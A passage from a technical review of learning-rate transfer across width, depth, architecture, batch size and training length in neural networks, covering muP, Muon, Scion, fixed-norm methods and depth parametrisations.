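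*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) studied networks that combine attention with state-space layers, which carry information along a text in a running state, and found clearly imperfect transfer in two designs. The models were trained with Muon on WikiText-103 for 20,000 steps. In both designs, the best rate was 0.01 at widths 256 and 512 but 0.005 at width 1,024. Copying 0.01 from the narrowest network to the widest raised the validation loss by 3.58% in one design and 7.83% in the other. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the loss rose with all three random seeds and an earlier run of the same sweeps gave the same best rates at the smallest and largest widths.

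These penalties are far larger than the one Ghosh and colleagues saw in GPT-2 models, where Muon's best learning rate also moved but the loss changed little around it. The penalty for an imperfect learning rate evidently depends on the architecture or the training set-up, even with the same kind of optimiser.

A correct norm is also not enough if the content of the update changes with width. Differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any one training example, adds random noise to the gradients. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) studied the case where this noise dominates. The noise's spectral norm grows like √n, while the gradient's stays about constant. Scaling the noisy update to the required norm therefore shrinks the useful part, to a quarter in a network 16 times as wide. In five-layer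 MLPs on CIFAR-10, the learning-rate curves for different widths then did not line up. Transfer also required each layer to have the same ratio of noise to signal in the proxy as in the target.

### Scion and limits on the weights

Muon controls the size of each update but not how large the weights grow. Scion, which Pethick and colleagues introduced in 2025, can control both. It finds the matrix with norm at most ρ that would lower the loss most if the loss were linear in the weights. If the norm is the spectral norm, this matrix is −ρO, so Muon is a special case. If the norm is the size of the largest entry, the matrix is −ρ times the sign of each gradient entry, which resembles Adam's update. Engineers can choose a different norm for each type of layer.

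The unconstrained version adds a small multiple of this matrix to the weights. The constrained version takes a weighted average of the two:

W ← (1 − γ) · W − γρ · O

The factor 1 − γ acts as weight decay. If the weights start with a spectral norm of at most ρ, their norm never exceeds ρ, because (1 − γ)ρ + γρ = ρ. If ρ is proportional to √(fan-out/fan-in), the weights and the updates both stay within the spectral condition, and the learning rate γ does not need to change with width.

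In *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) proved that width doesn't affect the best learning rate of constrained Scion, extending an earlier result for the unconstrained version. Settings tuned on small models also carried over in their experiments with GPTs, vision Transformers and an MLP-based image network.

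### Weights of fixed size

A stricter method rescales each weight matrix to its initial size after every step. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Hyperball, which does this using the Frobenius norm and also rescales each update to a fixed norm. If the two norms are equal, a learning rate of 0.01 makes every update 1% of the size of the weights. Weight decay also brings the relative update size to a steady value, but only after the weights have settled.

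Fixing the Frobenius norm doesn't guarantee the spectral condition. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so an n × n update with a Frobenius norm of √n has a spectral norm of 1 if all its singular values are equal, but √n if only one is nonzero. Well-aligned updates would therefore still need a learning rate proportional to 1/√n. Yang, Simon and Bernstein raised this objection to earlier methods of this type. Muon's updates have nearly equal singular values, so combining Muon with a fixed Frobenius norm removes the width factor.

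*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) develops this combination and calls it HyperP. It also shows that weight decay has almost no effect on such matrices, because the next rescaling undoes any shrinkage, so there is one less setting to tune. The derivation assumes that the weights themselves stretch most directions about equally, which may not remain true during training.

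Wen and colleagues found that Hyperball improved transfer across widths compared with ordinary weight decay. With Muon, in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, it also reduced the training tokens needed by 20–30%. The HyperP team tuned one base learning rate on a model with 208 million parameters and reused it in much larger runs, the largest using 6 × 10²¹ calculations. A Muon baseline with μP-style scaling would have needed 1.58 times as much computation to reach the same loss. Depth and training length also grew with width in these runs, and each has its own correction, so the result doesn't show how much the width rule contributed.

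*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) disputes the source of Hyperball's speed-up. It attributes Hyperball's behaviour to larger relative updates early in training, and reproduces that behaviour with ordinary Muon by changing only the learning-rate schedule. This weakens the case that fixed norms improve training. It does less to weaken the case that they help learning rates transfer, because they keep the relative update the same without a specially matched schedule.

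### Normalised Transformers

Loshchilov and colleagues introduced the Normalised Transformer, or nGPT, in 2024. Its architecture keeps the vector for each token at length 1, along with the rows or columns of every weight matrix. nGPT needs neither weight decay nor warm-up. Its learning rate did not transfer automatically across widths, however. The best rate changed when Shigida and colleagues widened 12-layer models from 8 attention heads to 40, which increased the width from 816 to 4,080 and the size from 0.26 billion to 3.22 billion parameters.

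The likely reason is that nGPT fixes the size of the weights but not of the updates. A row of length 1 has entries of size 1/√n, while Adam moves each entry by about η at any width. The relative update is then η√n, which is 2.2 times as large in the widest of these models as in the narrowest.

The modified version, νGPT, uses the n^(−3/4) rule for the hidden and readout layers and scales the embedding layer's learning rate as 1/√n. This restored transfer with no loss of performance. With μP's exponents, the best rate drifted slightly upwards, as one would expect if the hidden rates fell a little too fast.

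The exponent of ¾ is a compromise and doesn't follow from the architecture. Measured alignment was briefly high, then settled at exponents of about 0.5 to 0.6. It averaged about ¾ only when Shigida and colleagues gave more weight to the steps that lowered the loss most, and they acknowledge that this weighting may not be right. A model trained for much longer, or with other batch sizes, might need a different exponent.

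### The layers that still need their own rules

For hidden matrices, these methods mostly build μP's rule into the optimiser. Plain Muon's constant learning rate and μP's 1/n rate for Adam are both meant to keep the update's spectral norm constant across widths. Muon does this whatever the gradient looks like, but Adam does it only if the update is well aligned. νGPT still uses Adam, so it still needs an estimate of alignment.

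Outside the hidden layers, most of the separate rules remain:

| Method | Embedding rate | Hidden rate | Readout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| μP with Adam | constant | 1/n | 1/n |
| Plain Muon, with Adam outside the hidden layers | constant | constant | 1/n |
| Kimi version, with Adam outside the hidden layers | constant | 1/√n | 1/n |
| HyperP | constant | constant | constant |
| νGPT | 1/√n | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/4) |

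The spectral condition as stated doesn't apply to token embeddings, because their input is a single 1 among zeros and has length 1 instead of √fan-in. The relevant size is that of each token's own vector, so HyperP and the usual versions of Muon train this layer with ordinary Adam. νGPT's embedding rate looks different only because its embedding weights have size 1/√n, and relative to those weights the rate is also constant. Muon can't usefully orthogonalise trainable normalisation weights, because they are vectors, so they are also trained with Adam.

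In the readout layer, only the fan-in grows with width. Zheng and colleagues calculate that plain Muon there, with logits divided by n, would need a learning rate that grows like √n. HyperP instead holds the readout matrix at a fixed norm and uses a version of Adam with rescaled updates, which removes the width factor from its learning rate. An engineer who switches from Adam to Muon and drops all of μP's corrections would therefore get the hidden layers right but leave the readout layer with a learning rate too high for a wider network.

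## Changing depth, architecture or training length

μP and the spectral condition keep training similar as a network gets wider, but developers rarely enlarge a model in width alone. The larger model usually has more layers, trains on more data in larger batches, and may differ from the proxy in design. Each of these changes can move the best learning rate even if every exponent for width is right.

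### How the outputs of many blocks add up

A Transformer consists of residual blocks, which add their output to the vector they receive instead of replacing it:

new h = h + c · F(h)

Each attention layer is one such block F, and so is each inner layer that processes tokens separately. The multiplier c is normally 1, so after L blocks a token's vector is its embedding plus the sum of L outputs. Sums over depth grow at the same two rates as sums over width. Before training, the blocks' outputs are independent random vectors of about the same size, so their sum grows like √L. A training step changes every block in a direction that lowers the loss, so the changes mostly reinforce each other and their sum grows like L.

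The initial sum doesn't grow with L if c falls at least as fast as 1/√L. The sum of the changes stays at Θ(1) if each block contributes a change of about 1/L. If c = L^(−α), the updates to each block's weights must therefore scale as L^(α−1), and so must the learning rate with Adam. Any α between ½ and 1 meets both conditions.

Suppose that each block's initial output has size 1 and that one Adam step at the learning rate η changes it by 0.1:

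| | Multiplier | Learning rate | Sum of initial outputs | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 1 | η | 2 | 0.4 |
| 64 blocks, no correction | 1 | η | 8 | 6.4 |
| 64 blocks, α = ½ | 1/4 | η/4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 64 blocks, α = 1 | 1/16 | η | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Without a correction, the changes are 16 times as large in the deep network. The normalisation step before the readout layer only partly compensates for this, because the change relative to the sum still rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

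### The case for 1/√L and the case for 1/L

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, argued for α = ½ and called the result Depth-μP. At any larger α, the sum of the random initial outputs shrinks as the network deepens, and neighbouring blocks produce nearly the same output. Only α = ½ preserves what they call feature diversity. They used Depth-μP to train networks with thousands of residual blocks, and the best settings carried over from shallower networks.

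Their argument applies to blocks with a single weight matrix, whereas a Transformer's blocks have at least two. Leaving out φ, the output of a block with two matrices is W₂W₁h, and a training step changes it by

ΔW₂W₁h + W₂ΔW₁h + ΔW₂ΔW₁h

With α = ½, the updates ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ shrink like 1/√L, and so does the multiplier. Each of the first two terms then contributes 1/L per block, or Θ(1) over L blocks. The third contains two updates, so it contributes only L^(−3/2) per block and 1/√L in total. Making the network 16 times deeper divides the third term's size relative to the others by four. In a very deep network only the first two remain, so each block's output is linear in the changes to its weights, as in the kernel regime.

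With α = 1, the updates don't shrink, and all three terms contribute 1/L per block. Zheng and colleagues derive the 1/L rule from these contributions. They show that the same rule holds for blocks with three or more matrices, while blocks with one matrix allow both 1/√L and 1/L.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, reached the same rule by requiring each layer's features to depend nonlinearly on the weights of that layer and all earlier ones. The resulting parametrisation, CompleteP, also adjusts weight decay and Adam's ε.

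*GQA-μP* derives the 1/L rule more simply, from how far the whole network can stretch a vector. If each of 64 blocks stretches its input by at most a factor of 1 + 1/64, together they stretch it by at most about 2.7. Under 1/√L, the factor per block is 1 + 1/8 and the limit is about 1,900. This is a weak argument against 1/√L, however, because the network gets near that limit only if all the blocks push in the same direction, which random blocks don't do.

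Yang, Yu and colleagues found that 1/√L works less well for blocks with several matrices. In a Transformer trained on web text, the best settings shifted with depth. They concluded that no choice of α would fully solve the problem.

### Tests of the depth rules

Dey and colleagues tested that conclusion on Transformers with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens. With μP's width rules alone, the best learning rate and initial scale changed with depth, and deeper networks that reused the best two-layer settings did not consistently reach a lower loss. The same happened with α = ½. With α = 1, the best settings stayed about the same up to 128 layers, and deeper networks always did better.

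When the comparison was repeated in longer runs, with a more realistic 20 training tokens per parameter, the learning rate mattered much less, but the copied rate still gave the lowest losses with α = 1. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP to reach the same loss when each model had its best shape, and 34.4% less at 179 layers.

The depth rule also affects which ratio of width to depth looks best. Many developers make a Transformer's width about 100 times its number of layers, following an early study that used the standard parametrisation. With CompleteP, a ratio of about 10 was still close to the best. Deep models may have done badly in earlier comparisons partly because their learning rates were wrong.

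Later experiments disagree about whether 1/√L fails. Zheng and colleagues enlarged GPT-2-style models in width and depth together, and found that transfer was robust with the 1/L rule but often unreliable with 1/√L. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) found that the learning rate transferred across depth with both rules, and that 1/√L gave a slightly lower loss for their largest model. They normalised queries and keys, which makes training more stable, but transfer did not fail without this step.

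The Apple team noticed that the code released by Dey and colleagues used the same ε for the embeddings as for other weights, contrary to Dey and colleagues' own recommendation. That may not explain the disagreement, because Dey and colleagues set ε to 10⁻¹⁶ and report that its scaling hardly matters when it is small enough.

In November 2026, Pot and colleagues extended the depth rules to Scion, the optimiser that keeps both updates and weights within a fixed norm. Scion's updates have a different structure from Adam's, so the extension needed new proofs, but the result has the same form. With a multiplier of L^(−α) and a learning rate proportional to L^(α−1), the rate transfers across depth for both α = ½ and α = 1, but only α = 1 also gives full feature learning in every layer. Their experiments confirmed this.

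For a Transformer, 1/L seems the safer choice, since none of these four teams saw it fail. Whether 1/√L works appears to depend on details that nobody has identified.

### Layers with a different pattern of sums

μP's rules distinguish three kinds of layer. To apply them to a new design, one has to work out for every weight matrix how many terms each output adds up, whether that number grows with the model, and whether the terms line up during training. Some new layers turn out to be familiar ones.

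In a mixture-of-experts layer, each expert's matrices map width to width, so they follow the hidden-layer rule. The router turns a vector of width n into one score per expert. If the number of experts is fixed, the router has the same shape as a readout layer and follows the readout rule. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* uses these rules for models with eight experts. In a sweep at widths 128, 256 and 512, a base learning rate of 0.02 was the best or close to it each time.

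*μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) compares a scheme that corrects the router with a simpler one that leaves it uncorrected and treats each expert as an ordinary inner layer. The best learning rate rose slightly with width under both schemes, but the paper concludes that both transfer. It suggests that the rise comes from models that are very deep for their width, because they tolerate high learning rates poorly. On this evidence, correcting the router makes little difference to transfer.

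Adding experts is a different change because the layer's output is a sum over experts. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* divides this sum by both the number of experts and the depth. Adding experts can also change how many tokens each expert processes, which plain μP does not account for, as Peng and colleagues identified.

### Grouped-query attention

In ordinary attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting r query heads share one set of keys and values. The key and value matrices then have n inputs but only n/r outputs, and the network uses each output r times.

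Random initial weights of size 1/√n give such a matrix a spectral norm of about 1 + 1/√r. An Adam update whose entries all have size η and reinforce each other has a norm of ηn/√r. *GQA-μP* requires these two norms to stay in proportion as r changes, which gives

key and value learning rate = η₀ · (1 + √r) / (2n)

The factor of 2 makes the formula agree with the usual hidden-layer rule at r = 1. The learning rate is 1.5 times the usual one at r = 4, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 1.9 times at r = 8, as in the 70-billion-parameter version.

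The initial variance stays at 1/n. Repeating the same keys r times raises the spectral norm of the full set of key weights (the most they can stretch any input) from about 2 to 1 + √r. The weights still stretch a typical random input as much as before, so *GQA-μP* measures the initial weights by their average stretch instead of their spectral norm.

*GQA-μP* trained models of one size with r between 1 and 12, on 10 tokens per parameter. With ordinary μP, the best learning rate shifted as r changed. The activations passed the coordinate check, but the spectral norms of the weight updates revealed the fault. With the new formula, the best rates fell within a much narrower range, though results were noisier with fewer key and value heads. The paper advises caution and suggests avoiding grouped-query attention where transfer is essential.

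That advice may be stronger than most engineers need. If the proxy and the target have the same r, the new factor is the same for both, so it cancels when the learning rate is copied. Lingle found that sharing keys and values between heads did not disturb transfer across widths, but the experiment tested rates a factor of four apart, so a shift by a factor of 1.5 or 2 could have gone unnoticed.

### Hybrids of Transformer and state-space layers

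μP is harder to apply to state-space layers. The theory behind it does not cover three operations in Mamba, the best-known state-space design, and earlier work had derived special learning rates and initial scales for them. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (October 2026) tested whether hybrid models trained with AdamW need these rules.

The team trained seven designs at widths 256, 512 and 1,024: a pure Transformer, a pure Mamba network and five mixtures. The runs lasted 2,000 steps on WikiText-2:

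| Rules | Designs in which the best learning rate changed with width |
|---|---|
| Standard parametrisation | 7 of 7 |
| Plain μP, with no special treatment of Mamba | 0 of 7 |
| μP with the special rules for Mamba | 6 of the 6 with Mamba layers |

In longer runs, the special rules also gave a loss 5–8% higher than plain μP did at the same learning rate. One likely reason is that their derivation lets the size of the running state grow without limit, whereas the usual Mamba software keeps it at 16. The team also credits Adam with evening out the very different gradients of the two kinds of layer, an explanation that fits the weaker transfer they found with Muon.

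The coordinate check was misleading here too. Every set of rules failed it on the hybrids, including the one that allowed transfer, whereas with grouped-query attention the check had passed but transfer had failed.

Plain μP, which has no depth rule, also kept the same best rate at every depth from 4 to 32 layers. This seems to contradict Dey and colleagues, but the depth range was much smaller than theirs, and each learning rate on the main grid was about three times the one before. If the best rate fell as 1/√L, it would change by a factor of 2.8 over this range, about one step of the grid. The runs were also short, and a finer sweep found similar losses at base rates from 0.5 to 1.5.

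### Unrelated architectures

No known rule carries a learning rate from one architecture to an unrelated one, such as from a convolutional network to a Transformer. μP and its extensions describe how the best rate changes as one design grows, but they don't give the constant factor that multiplies it. That constant depends on the design, so anyone who changes the design has to tune a new proxy model.

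*Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives one depth law for convolutional networks, ResNets and Transformers, based on the average size of the first SGD step's effect on the activations. In all three, the learning rate falls with depth L as L^(−3/2), so a network four times as deep needs one-eighth the learning rate. The constant of proportionality still comes from a sweep at some reference depth.

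*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (Hou, Graham and Yurtsever, 2026) comes closer to a universal setting. It pairs matrices in a Transformer, such as those for queries and keys, and rescales both to a fixed norm after every step. Extra factors between the two matrices absorb the scale that this removes. The learning rate of each matrix then depends only on its shape and a single constant.

They found the constant, 0.0217, on small vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and reused it for three families of image models on ImageNet and for GPT-2-style language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The results roughly matched those of ordinary networks tuned individually. Small images and language are very different tasks, but all these models are Transformers with the same pairs of matrices. The method also changes how the network trains, so it can't predict the best rate for an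 ordinary network.

### Longer runs and smaller learning rates

In 2022, *Tensor Programs V* reported that settings roughly carry over between training lengths and batch sizes. Later experiments with finer comparisons found that smaller learning rates work better for longer runs.

A simple random-walk argument explains why longer runs need lower learning rates. Late in training, noise from the choice of batch dominates the gradient of a single weight, so each Adam step moves the weight by about the learning rate η in a nearly random direction. After T steps, the weight has wandered about η√T. Lowering η like 1/√T can keep this random movement the same size in a longer run, while the useful movement, which always points the same way, grows. For example, a weight wanders about 0.1 in 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, and a run of 40,000 steps needs a rate of 0.0005 for the same distance.

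Mlodozeniec and colleagues make this argument with a stochastic differential equation, and their sweeps support it. At a constant batch size, the best learning rate fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/√T.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, from July 2026, uses a slower decrease, the cube-root rule:

best rate for T steps = best rate for T₀ steps × (T/T₀)^(−1/3)

In its mixture-of-experts models, the best base rate for 5,000 steps was 0.02. The longest run had 376,000 steps, about 75 times as many. The cube-root rule divides the rate by 4.2, the cube root of 75, which gives 0.0047 (the run used 0.0048). The square-root rule would give 0.0023.

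The paper's test of the cube-root rule covered 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps, so the learning rate for the longest run is an extrapolation. A sweep at that length would have taken too much compute. Between 5,000 and 20,000 steps, the cube-root rule lowers the rate by a factor of 1.6 and the square-root rule by a factor of 2, a difference that is hard to see in a sweep. The test also used AdamW, while the long runs used Muon for the matrices.

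Other estimates leave the exponent uncertain. Zhou and colleagues fitted a law with an exponent of 0.35, close to a cube root. Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite earlier work by Johan Bjorck and colleagues in which the exponent ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on model size. The learning-rate schedule may also matter, since Zhou and colleagues kept the rate constant and the Apple team lowered it along a cosine curve.

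The Apple team also tried 4,842 schedules that lower the learning rate in steps, at five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one. An engineer who stops a long run early to save on tuning will therefore not reproduce the best short run.

### Batch size and the combined rules

The same argument applies to batch size. If the total amount of data stays the same, quadrupling the batch size cuts the number of steps to a quarter, so keeping η√T constant requires doubling the learning rate. The Apple team found, as Lingle had, that the best rate transferred across batch sizes with this correction. Without it, the best rate shifted. The argument treats training as many small steps, so the team expects it to fail for very large batches.

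If the data and the batch size grow fourfold, the number of steps and the learning rate don't change. The team also tested this case and found almost perfect transfer.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues combined these corrections with those for width and depth. Suppose a model becomes four times as wide and four times as deep, which gives it about 64 times as many parameters. It trains on 64 times as much data in batches four times as large, and therefore for 16 times as many steps. With α = 1, each setting changes by these factors:

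| Setting | Width × 4 | Depth × 4 | Steps × 16 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden layers | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Learning rate, embeddings | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Learning rate, readout | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Weight-decay coefficient, hidden layers | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Multiplier on each residual block | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Number of steps over which Adam averages gradients | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

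The width column includes independent weight decay. Over the whole enlargement, the decay per step in the hidden layers falls by a factor of 16, so the weights average past updates over 16 times as many steps. This is the same share of the longer run, which agrees with the constant averaging time that Wang and Aitchison proposed. *GQA-μP* reports that this share also carried over slightly better than the decay coefficient when width, depth, batch size and training length increased together.

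When model size and training data grew together, adding the corrections for training length to those for width and depth led to lower losses at large scale. The Apple team also used the combined rules to transfer many more settings than usual. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, initial scale and Adam's constants separately for 13 types of weights in a model with 50 million parameters. The model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss when each setting had a single tuned value for the whole network.

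They then copied the separate settings to a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 26 billion training tokens, about 420 times the computation. The settings still beat the copied single values, but the saving in training shrank to roughly a quarter. The team doesn't know whether separate settings matter less in large models or the rules carry them over imperfectly. All the experiments used one dataset and a cosine schedule, and the best peak rate may depend differently on training length under another schedule.
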